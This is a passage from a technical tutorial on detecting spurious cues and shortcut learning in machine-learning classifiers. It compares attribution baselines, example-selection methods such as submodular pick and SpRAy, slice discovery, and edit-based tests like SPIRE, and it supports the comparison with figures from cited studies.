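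When a model combines a cue with proper evidence, the baseline also affects how credit is divided between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of a model whose output is x₁ × x₂, for an input where both features are 1. Suppose x₁ is a tag and x₂ is a shadow on the lung. With a baseline of (0, 0), both features increase together and each gets a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the tag is already present, so the shadow gets the full score of 1 and the tag gets 0. Both results are correct, but only the first would alert a tester to the tag.

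Blank baselines can be unrealistic too. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that an all-black or noisy image is unlike any plausible input a medical model has encountered. It favours counterfactual baselines, such as a version of the same scan without the disease. This makes the comparison more realistic, but if the healthy version still contained the hospital's tag, the tag would score zero even if the model relied on it.

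### Greyed-out patches

LIME's reference for images is a grey patch. This works for cues that fit within a patch, such as a tag, but not for cues spread over the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photos as "retro". The presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain this behaviour, because the model relies on the overall tone. A model that relied on the contrast of a particular hospital's X-ray machine would pose the same problem.

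Greyed-out images are also unlike ordinary photos. If the output drops when a patch turns grey, a heatmap does not show whether the cause is the loss of what the patch contained or the grey area itself.

### How much the choice matters

The number of reference cases is often small. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, note that parts of the standard SHAP software pick 100 cases at random if the reference dataset is larger than that. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how stable the results are with 100 cases by explaining each prediction five times, drawing new reference cases each time, and comparing every pair of runs. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, it differed in 4.4% and 5.9%.

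Using more reference cases made the top-ranked features more consistent. On the large credit dataset, the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 cases to 19% with 1,600. Some of the variation may come from other random steps in the calculation, which the researchers could not fully control. The scores changed little, which suggests that features with similar scores were swapping places. A dominant shortcut would probably stay at the top, but a weaker one could drop out of a short list of features.

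Testers can estimate this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. Merrick and Taly calculate it from the scores of single comparisons, as the average score ± 1.96 × the scores' standard deviation / √N, where N is the number of reference cases. In the bicycle example, the interval for the hour of the day was −36 to 15 with 100 reference cases and 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

Stable results are not necessarily representative. Hwang, Lee and colleagues also replaced the reference data with 100 typical cases, computed by grouping similar ones. This made repeated runs agree more, but it changed what the input was compared with. For a decision tree on the credit data, using the typical cases gave different top three features from using the full reference data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

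Other studies found smaller effects. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of building materials, found negligible differences between using 150 and 200 reference cases, but it averaged each feature's importance over the test set, which can hide changes in individual explanations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), using zeros or average values as the reference mostly gave similar results, but where the results differed substantially, average values were better.

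No baseline works best in every case. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons, including one in which baselines of zeros gave poor results and another in which no baseline tested was best.

According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of reference data matters little as long as they resemble the training data. This fits the linear formula, because a cue has to vary in the training data to correlate with the label, so it will normally vary in a large random sample of those data too. Reference data are more likely to distort the explanation when the cases all come from one hospital or one class, or when someone has picked them to give a certain result. Laberge and colleagues found that selectively chosen reference data can cut a sensitive feature's score by up to 90%.

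### How the features are encoded

How a feature is represented can also change its score. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained one person's result from a model that predicts income. Age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. They then grouped ages into 12 ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, without changing the model. The weight fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place.

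The linear formula suggests why this can happen. An age of 30 may be unusual in the reference data, while "under 50" is common, so grouping ages makes the person look more like the reference cases. When the researchers also retrained the model on grouped ages, the rank of age shifted by up to 20 places for some people. That shift may partly reflect a real change in the model. In a dataset about public health insurance, merging Black and White people into one category reduced the importance of race to almost nothing.

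Developers often split a category, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, into a separate yes-or-no column for each possible value. This spreads the score for "hospital" over many columns, each of which may look unimportant, so Hwang, Bell and colleagues add the columns' scores together. Treating the columns as separate features can also create impossible inputs, such as an X-ray from two hospitals at once. Hwang, Lee and colleagues avoid both problems by applying SHAP to the original category and converting it into columns afterwards, as part of the model's own processing.

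## Choosing which examples to explain

Good reference data are of little use unless someone looks at an input that contains the cue. A tester who suspects a particular cue can search for inputs that contain it. Without a suspicion, the tester has to pick a few inputs out of thousands, and how they pick affects which shortcuts they can find.

### Inspection budgets

Ribeiro and colleagues define the budget, B, as the number of explanations a person is willing to look at. Budgets are usually small because reading explanations takes time, sometimes a specialist's.

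Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, planted a shortcut that is easy to miss when only a few examples are explained. From a training set of film-review sentences, they removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie", so that the word appeared only in positive ones. They then trained BERT, a standard language model, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. On test sentences containing "movie", its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so if the model were otherwise right 90% of the time, the shortcut would lower its overall accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points.

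Heatmaps of sentences with "movie" made the shortcut easy to notice, while heatmaps of other sentences gave no sign of it. If a share p of the inputs contains the cue and the tester draws B inputs at random, the chance of seeing the cue at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^B

The table uses p = 3.3%, the upper limit for "movie". It also gives the chance of seeing the cue twice, because a single odd highlight is easy to dismiss as coincidence.

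| Inputs drawn at random | Cue appears at least once | Cue appears at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 4% |
| 20 | 49% | 14% |
| 50 | 81% | 49% |
| 90 | 95% | 80% |

Idahl and colleagues use two measures to describe such cues. Coverage is the share of all inputs that contain the cue, and productivity is the share of those inputs that belong to the cue's most common class. In the newsgroup data, "Posting" had a coverage of 22% and a productivity of 99%. In the altered review data, "movie" had a productivity of 100% but a coverage below 3.3%. A model can learn a cue with high productivity even if its coverage is so low that a tester is unlikely to see it.

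Many studies of explanations avoid this problem by showing people only inputs that contain the cue. They measure how often people notice a cue they are shown, but not how often people would come across it. Suppose 80% of people notice a cue if it appears among the inputs they see. With 20 random draws and a coverage of 3.3%, the chance that the cue appears at least once is about 0.49, so only about 39% of people would find it (0.49 × 0.80).

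An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues has this limitation. They deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. At first, 12 students mentioned snow as a feature it might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw the explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The experiment shows that people can interpret such explanations, although some may have changed their minds because they answered the same questions twice. But about half of the ten photos contained snow, and two contradicted the link between snow and wolves. A tester choosing photos from a large dataset could not count on such a helpful selection.

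### Covering the important features

Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed submodular pick, called SP-LIME when combined with LIME, as a better way to choose inputs within the budget. It selects inputs whose explanations together contain as many important features as possible, without repeating them.

The procedure first explains every input in the dataset and puts the results in a matrix W, with one row per input and one column per feature. For text, the features are words, and Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of document i, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an overall importance:

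Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

The coverage of a set of documents (not the same as a cue's coverage above) is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure looks for the set of B documents with the highest coverage. Checking every possible set would take too long, so it adds one document at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. The resulting set is guaranteed to have at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

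Here is a small invented example with five film reviews, where 1 means that a word appears in the explanation.

| Review | great | plot | acting | dull | slow | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

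Review B has the highest coverage (1.73 + 1.73 + 1.00 = 4.46), so it comes first. Review A would now add nothing, because B already covers both of its words. C would add 1.41, D 2.41 and E 1.00, so D comes next. A tester who reads only two reviews never sees "movie", but one who reads three would also get review E.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick with simulated users and reviews of books and DVDs. They added ten artificial features that correlated with the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Then they trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy was almost equal but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated users distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations, and chose the classifier that depended less on such features. They chose the better classifier more often with submodular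 pick than with random selection, especially when they saw only a few explanations.

Human participants comparing the two newsgroup classifiers also chose the better one more often when submodular pick had selected the documents. In another experiment, participants tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Each person saw ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the marked words before showing it to new people. After three rounds, participants had removed 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random selection. The classifiers improved using submodular pick were also more accurate on the separate web pages.

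None of these experiments tested a rare cue. Each artificial feature appeared in about 15% of the validation reviews, so a random sample of 20 would include any given feature 96% of the time. The method's ranking of "movie" depends on the other words, and most words in a collection of reviews are rarer than 3.3%, so "movie" could rank fairly high. In 1,000 reviews, a word with a weight of 0.5 in 33 explanations would have an importance of 4.1, compared with 0.7 for a word with the same weight in only one. The procedure might therefore select a review containing "movie" early on. After that, the word counts as covered and adds nothing to the score of other reviews that contain it, so the tester may see the cue only once, among other words that look reasonable.

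Images are harder, because the procedure has to match patches that show the same thing in different images. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing colours or other properties of the patches, but left this for future work. The procedure also has to explain the whole dataset before it produces a result. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, so 1,000 images would have taken about a week.

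### Clustering heatmaps

Another way to use explanations of the whole dataset is to sort them into groups and look at a few from each. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) introduced such a method, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

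The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the model's output back through the layers until each pixel has a share of it. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps for one class to the same size and links each one to those most similar to it. It then looks for groups of heatmaps with many links within them and few between them.

To estimate the number of groups, the researchers use a matrix W, in which an entry is 1 if two heatmaps are linked and 0 otherwise, and a diagonal matrix D, which holds each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L = D − W equals the number of completely separate groups. Groups in real data usually have some links between them, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. For example, eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 would suggest four groups.

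They applied SpRAy to two classifiers of PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos with 20 kinds of object. One was an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Its heatmaps for horse photos fell into four groups:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright photos
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide photos

About a fifth of the horse photos had a line of text in a lower corner naming where the photo came from. Nobody seems to have noticed this tag in years of using the benchmark. The test scores did not show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. The classifier's average precision for horses was 80.45%, almost the same as the 81.60% of a neural network that did not use the tag.

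Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited photos to check that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photo, the classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photo of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. The check matters because heatmaps can also highlight watermarks that a model does not use, as the cat and dog experiments showed.

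The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse case does not show that clustering finds shortcuts people would miss. Their aeroplane result is better evidence, because it involved a shortcut they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square images, so they had filled the empty space around each photo by repeating the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane photos, this usually produced a plain blue border. SpRAy indicated that the network had several distinct ways of recognising aeroplanes, one of which used this border. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

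This method has the advantage of not needing misclassified examples. The tagged horse photos were aligned examples, which the classifier got right. But a person still has to interpret the clusters and decide which ones are a problem. The method split the tagged photos into two groups because the tag's position differed between upright and wide photos, and a cue that can appear anywhere in the image might not form a group at all. Hurdles, like the source tag, have nothing to do with the shape of a horse, but they are a plausible clue that a photo shows one, and a developer might accept them.

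### Grouping errors into slices

Slice discovery starts from the model's errors instead of its explanations. A slice is a group of similar inputs on which a model does worse than on the rest. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which a group S is an error slice if

average error on S − average error on all inputs > τ

for a threshold τ chosen in advance. The difficulty is to find groups that also have something in common that a person can name.

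Most methods use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input in such a way that similar inputs have similar numbers. PlaneSpot, from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, is a simple example. It works on one class at a time:

1. It takes the activity in the model's last hidden layer as the embedding of each image.
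2. It compresses each embedding to two numbers, so that every image becomes a point on a plane.
3. It adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. Images that are close together on the plane and have similar confidence are now close in all three dimensions.
4. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the points, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters.
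5. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

Under this ranking, a cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 8 (0.4 × 20) and comes before a cluster of 10 images with 8 errors, which scores 6.4 (0.8 × 8). The tester then looks at images from the top clusters and tries to describe what they share.

*Domino* (2022) uses CLIP embeddings instead of the model's own, so it needs only the model's answers and works on models available only through an online service. Because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, Domino can also propose a description of a slice by finding the phrase whose embedding best matches it.

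### Tests with planted blind spots

Developers of slice methods rarely know all the slices on which a real model does badly, so they cannot tell how many a method missed. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which trains networks with known blind spots. It generates simple pictures of shapes and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. To create a blind spot, it mislabels every training picture with a certain combination of properties, such as a square together with a large blue circle on a grey background. The test pictures have correct labels. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and close to 0% inside them.

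The researchers tested four methods on 100 such networks, each with one to three blind spots. Each method returned groups of pictures. A group counted as part of a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's pictures came from it, and a blind spot counted as found if the groups that were part of it together contained at least 80% of its pictures. The researchers also planted blind spots in networks trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos. One network, for instance, had to recognise animals but learned to miss zebras, as well as elephants that appeared with people. For COCO they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

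| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Blind spots found, photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The share of false groups leaves out networks in which a method found no blind spot, which makes the weaker methods look better than they are. The photo experiments have no such figure because their networks may have had blind spots besides the planted ones.

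All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had more of them. Much of the failure came from merging several blind spots into one group. In the experiments with shapes, every method except Spotlight was also worse at finding blind spots that involved more properties and therefore fewer pictures. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a rare cue, especially since the planted blind spots were extreme. A network that gets nearly everything wrong in a slice is easier to catch than one whose accuracy there is only 20 points lower. Training on wrong labels also differs from learning a shortcut, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether natural blind spots behave the same way.

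### Whether people can describe a slice

Finding a group of errors is only useful if people can work out what the errors have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this for a network trained on COCO photos. The researchers did not plant any errors.

The researchers generated 20 slices with Domino, 20 with PlaneSpot, and 20 by picking misclassified photos at random. The slices covered five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each participant saw up to 20 photos from each of 12 slices and, for each slice, described a group of photos on which the model did badly. Three participants described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

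To check a description, the researchers searched for other photos that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found enough photos (at least 15) for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on comparable photos of the same kind of object.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photos that fit the description, out of 20 |
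|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Participants found significantly more fitting photos in the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot than in the random errors, but only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct descriptions. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots in COCO networks than Domino, but it did not have that advantage here. A method's score for recovering planted slices may therefore be a poor guide to how well it helps people.

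Descriptions that fitted more of the photos were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. An example from Plumb and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. A slice method that looks for errors may collect the other 10%. Every photo in the slice shows a zebra with people, and the model gets all of them wrong, so a tester would wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such photos.

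People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one they all recognised as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions.

The accuracy figures are approximate because Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for matching photos, and CLIP tends to return clear, typical ones. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photos CLIP returned for a general search, but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. To reduce this bias, the researchers compared each group with other photos CLIP retrieved. Their main findings held with other search and comparison methods. A tester can do a similar check by collecting new inputs that fit the description before acting on it.

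### Recent slice methods

Several newer methods try to make slices easier to interpret or less dependent on chance. *GH-ESD* starts with hypotheses about what might cause errors in tasks such as object detection. It scores how strongly each object matches a hypothesis, then tests whether errors become more frequent as the match gets stronger, so the slice doesn't need a sharp boundary. If the hypothesis is that a model fails on small and partly hidden objects, the error rate should rise steadily as objects become smaller and more hidden.

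*CB-SLICE* (2026) builds slices from concepts that people can name, and compares its results with those of other methods using measures that include Precision@10. For each true slice, Precision@10 uses the returned slice whose ten most typical inputs include the most members of the true slice. The fraction of those ten inputs that belong to the true slice is then averaged over all true slices. If the best matches for two true slices contain 9 and 5 correct inputs, the score is 0.7. Returning extra false slices never lowers this score, so it should be read together with a false discovery rate like the one in SpotCheck.

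A slice can also be defined by what its examples lack. In the hospital-tag example, the model misses the diseased patients whose X-rays have no tag, and people can easily overlook a missing tag. *CASPER* (2026) describes an approach called LADDER that may help. It searches for sentences naming attributes that are linked to the errors, then collects images that lack those attributes.

For language models, the search often uses recorded properties of a question instead of an embedding. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports results from SliceLine, a program that looks for combinations of properties with high error rates. In one controlled test, the error rate was 88% on questions that needed a long chain of steps and whose target did not appear late in the text. Among those that also met a condition on format, it was 95%. The paper treats such combinations as candidates, not confirmed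 findings, because the search selects them for their high error rates.

This caution is justified because a search over many combinations will flag some by chance. Ten yes-or-no properties can form 1,160 combinations of one to three conditions. Even if none of the properties affected the errors, testing every combination at the usual 5% level would flag about 58 of them. Testers should therefore search for slices in one part of the data and measure those slices' error rates in another.

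### How practitioners look for problems

People who choose inputs by hand also tend to start from errors. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, interviewed 18 practitioners to help design a debugging tool, then watched 18 practitioners use it for an hour each. The tool had heatmaps, lists of features the model used for each class, a search function, and a table showing which classes the model confused.

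The model sorted photos of birds into ten species, and the researchers had planted several problems in its training data. Every training photo of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the model's reliance on the cactus caused visible errors when test photos lacked one. The model also recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them, but this caused no visible errors because the test photos showed water too.

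Participants identified and proposed fixes for 3.5 problems on average. They usually began with the table of confused classes, and did not think to look for shortcuts behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them. Some found one by accident while comparing heatmaps of wrong and right predictions side by side. Others noticed words such as "water" and "branch" in the list of features for the whole dataset, which seemed odd reasons for identifying a bird. The average is probably higher than it would be in practice, because the researchers let participants explore freely and then raised four specific failures with them.

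Some participants assumed that whatever a heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified photo must be a proper feature, so they would miss any shortcut on aligned examples. Others formed a theory from very few photos and did not check it. One participant decided that the model relied on colour for most species, looked for photos that fitted this idea, and stopped searching for other problems. Balayn and colleagues found that single heatmaps and summaries of the whole dataset worked best together, because summaries revealed frequent features and individual photos helped explain rare errors.

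### A rare tag under each method

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 X-rays, and 30 of them have a hospital tag. All 30 come from diseased patients, and the model classifies them correctly. A random sample of 20 X-rays would include at least one with a tag about 46% of the time.

Slice discovery would not flag these 30 images, whatever the budget, because the model makes no errors on them. Clustering heatmaps could group them separately if the tag is always in the same corner and the heatmaps highlight it. Submodular pick could select one of them, but only if it can recognise the tag as the same feature in different images.

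If the test set also contains five tagged X-rays of healthy patients, all misclassified, slice discovery has errors it can group. A cluster of only these five would score 5 in PlaneSpot's ranking (an error rate of 1.0 × 5 errors). But a cluster of 100 blurry X-rays with 30 errors would score 9 (0.3 × 30) and rank first. The method might also merge the five images with other errors, as it often did in SpotCheck.

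Reserving part of the budget for correct predictions, and choosing those by their explanations, is therefore sensible. Errors are still worth examining because they can include conflicting examples that show how a shortcut affects the model's answers.

### Finding more inputs with the same cue

Once testers have found a few inputs with a suspicious cue, they can find others without relying on random draws. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this that builds on methods such as SpRAy. Developers and medical experts first review images with unusual heatmaps, or unusual features inside the network, and decide whether these point to a problem. The images they pick out serve as examples of the cue.

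The procedure then compares the network's internal activity on these examples with its activity on other images, and computes a direction h that represents the cue. Every remaining image x gets a score:

bias score = h · a(x)

where a(x) is the network's internal activity for that image. The score is high if the activity points strongly in the direction of the cue. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, and compute the direction again with the larger set of examples. In the example with 30 tagged X-rays, a good direction would put most of the remaining ones near the top of the list, where 90 random draws would turn up only about three.

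Pahde and colleagues applied this to skin photos, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. The cues included rulers and plasters next to skin lesions, and pacemakers in chest X-rays. The direction can be inaccurate if other features often appear with the cue, so they compute it with a method that is less sensitive to those features.

An image with a high score probably contains the cue, but the model may not have used it. The researchers also describe a version that replaces a(x) with scores for how much each part of the internal activity contributed to a particular class. This can help when a feature is a spurious cue for one class but proper evidence for another.

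## Turning a suspected shortcut into test inputs

A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag on one X-ray raises the suspicion that the model may have used the tag for that prediction. To find out whether the model relies on tags in general, the tester has to state which inputs the suspicion covers and how the model would behave on them if the suspicion were true. The tester can then look for existing inputs that test this, or make new ones by adding or removing tags.

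### Stating the suspicion as a rule

Readers can easily generalise too quickly from a single explanation. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. For one positive sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores common ones such as "for" and "the".

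Zhou and colleagues turn such a conclusion into a rule with two parts: a test that decides which words the rule covers, and a range in which their attributions should fall. They rate each rule on three measures:

- Coverage is the share of all words in the data that the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those words whose attribution really falls in the range.
- Sharpness is the share of all attributions in the data that fall outside the range, so a narrow range scores high.

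The rule suggested by "memorable" is that all words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.479 and 1. It has a coverage of 1.6% and a sharpness of 99.8%, but a validity of only 3.1%. For the rule to hold about 90% of the time, the range must be widened to between −0.01 and 1, which lowers the sharpness to 28.6%. The rule that common words score between −0.05 and 0.05 holds 64% of the time.

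Even when Zhou and colleagues derived rules from the explanations of ten sentences, only one of their approaches produced a rule with a validity above 80%, and that rule concerned common words. Rules based on a belief about how the model should work were often wrong. Submodular pick, the selection method from the previous section, generally led to less valid rules than random selection, because it under-represents common words.

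Writing rules on 300 sentences and then measuring them on 1,910 others gave better results. A set of nine rules covered every word and held for 89.4% of the words in the new sentences. But the attribution ranges the rules allowed were so wide that a randomly chosen attribution would have fallen within them about 75% of the time. Each set of rules took about three hours to write.

These rules describe attributions, and some attribution methods highlight cues that the model does not use. A tester therefore also needs a rule about the model's predictions, such as "The model is more likely to classify a healthy patient as diseased if the X-ray has a hospital tag."

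### Finding conflicting examples

The test that takes the least work uses conflicting examples that already exist. In the invented test set from the first section, the model that combines the lungs with the tag would classify 10 of the 25 tagged healthy patients as diseased, but only about 5 of the 475 untagged ones.

This difference fits the rule, but it could have another cause. Suppose the hospital that uses tags also has an older X-ray machine that produces lower-contrast images. A model that relied on contrast instead of the tag could make the same errors.

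If a dataset has too few conflicting examples, people can write more. In natural language inference, a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment if the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradiction if the two contradict each other, and neutral otherwise. Models often treat shared words as a sign of entailment. HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut, includes pairs that share words although the hypothesis does not follow, such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse".

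In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and tested it on HANS. Its overall accuracy was 52.4%. BERT was right on more than 97% of the pairs in which the hypothesis followed from the premise, but its accuracy was 9.5%, 5.3% and 1.4% on the three kinds of pairs in which the hypothesis did not follow.

A contrast set consists of existing test inputs that people have changed slightly by hand, usually so that the correct label changes too. For a model that has learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review, a tester could change "The movie is a delight" to "The movie is a chore". The cue stays but the label changes, which creates a conflicting example. A counterfactual edit instead changes the cue and keeps the label. Writing contrast sets takes time. Templates can generate examples automatically and faster, but Ravuru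 and Srivastava consider them brittle.

Testers can also select conflicting examples automatically, without naming a cue. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, compared three ways of choosing test examples that oppose the usual patterns in a dataset:

- **Hard to learn:** examples for which a smaller model had little confidence in the correct answer during training.
- **Partial input:** examples that are hard for a model that sees only the hypothesis. Such a model cannot do the task properly, so its successes must come from cues.
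- **Minority label:** examples whose label differs from that of most similar examples, where similarity depends on a trained model's internal activity.

They used these test sets to evaluate a large version of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. They also retrained it after removing all examples of the chosen kind from the training data.

| MultiNLI test examples | Accuracy, full training data | Accuracy, opposing examples removed from training |
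|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Hard to learn | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| Partial input | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Minority label | 71.9% | 50.5% |

Removing the same number of training examples at random made almost no difference, so the model had benefited from the relatively few examples that opposed the usual patterns.

The low accuracy on hard-to-learn examples is weak evidence of shortcuts, because a similar model had already struggled with these examples and some may be ambiguous or mislabelled. The partial-input result is easier to interpret, but an example that is hard for a hypothesis-only model may still contain a cue that involves both sentences, such as shared words. All three test sets can show that a model does worse when common patterns fail, but not which cue is responsible.

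### Adding and removing the cue

An edit can separate the tag from the contrast by changing only one of them. The table compares the model that uses the tag with one that uses the contrast. Each entry is the number of patients that the model classifies as diseased, and the numbers are invented.

| X-rays | Model that uses the tag | Model that uses the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 25 healthy patients, with tag | 10 | 10 |
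| The same 25, tag erased | 0 | 10 |
| 200 healthy patients, no tag | 2 | 2 |
| The same 200, tag pasted in | 80 | 2 |
| 200 diseased patients, with tag | 198 | 198 |
| The same 200, tag erased | 120 | 198 |

The two models give the same results on all the original images and differ only on the edited ones. Pasting in tags also provides 200 conflicting examples, compared with 25 in the test set. Pasting them in makes the first model wrongly flag 78 more healthy patients, and erasing tags makes it miss 78 more diseased ones. The pasting test in effect measures Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score, which here is 78 out of 198, or 0.39.

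Such an edit is informative only if the correct label stays the same and nothing else important changes. This is easy with a tag in the corner of an X-ray. A chest drain is harder because it may cross the lung, so a tester who erases it has to fill in the lung tissue behind it and could add or remove signs of disease. Even a careful edit may affect the model's output simply because the image has changed, so testers compare it with a placebo edit, a harmless edit of similar size.

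### Hiding objects in photos

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced SPIRE, an early method that tests many suspected cues by adding objects to photos or removing them. The paper uses COCO, the collection of everyday photos from the previous section, in which people have outlined the objects. These outlines make it possible to cover one object with a grey box and leave the rest of the photo unchanged.

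For each pair of objects, such as a tennis racket and a person, SPIRE sorts the photos into four groups: those with both objects, only the racket, only the person, or neither. An edit moves a photo from one group to another. SPIRE measures reliance on people as

P(prediction for "racket" changes when the people are hidden | photo contains both)

For one model, this was 63%. SPIRE repeats the measurement for all pairs of objects and ranks the pairs, and a person then decides which of the strongest patterns are spurious. Because SPIRE counts changes in either direction, it also finds cues that make the model less likely to predict a label. In one experiment, a model learned that the presence of a cat meant there was no tie.

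Results on unedited photos confirmed that the model relied on people to detect tennis rackets. It detected 86.6% of rackets in photos with people and 41.2% in photos without them, and it reported non-existent rackets only in photos with people. Most COCO photos of rackets include people, so the model did well on the dataset overall. If only half of them did, it would detect 63.9% of the rackets, the average of the two rates.

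Editing changed the prediction in 63% of the photos, a larger effect than the 45-point difference in detection between unedited photos with and without people. The grey boxes themselves may have disrupted the model's predictions, or they may have hidden the hand holding the racket. Photos of rackets without people may also be easier for other reasons, such as the racket being larger. Unedited conflicting examples are therefore a useful check on edits, although neither method measures exactly how much the model relies on the shortcut.

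Edits can also correct a misleading explanation. Plumb and colleagues found that a model no longer detected the racket in a photo when they hid the person, but still reported one when they hid the racket itself. Yet the heatmap they show could lead a reader to think the model was not using the person.

SPIRE's main limitation is that it requires the locations of objects in the images. It could test whether a model relies on hospital tags if someone had outlined them, but it would not discover the tags in a dataset without those outlines. Some tasks also limit which edits are possible. In a photo of a person with a racket, a tester can hide either one, and hiding the racket changes the correct answer in a known way. But no simple edit turns a photo of a street into one of a runway.

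### Generating a change that flips the prediction

Visual counterfactual generators change an image until the prediction flips, and the tester doesn't have to suspect a particular cue first. Delzer and Bender used one on a classifier that distinguished smiling from non-smiling faces. They had added a watermark to every photo and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces.

For photos of people who were not smiling, the generator either added a smile or left the mouth the same and made the watermark bolder. The classifier was right to change its answer when a smile was added. The images with a bolder watermark reveal the cue and are also ready-made conflicting examples, because the classifier associates the watermark with "smiling" and the correct label is still "not smiling".

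A useful change to an image should be small but large enough for a person to notice. Each change should involve only one feature, and different changes should reveal different features. The image also has to remain realistic, because faint noise that is meaningless to people can change a classifier's output.

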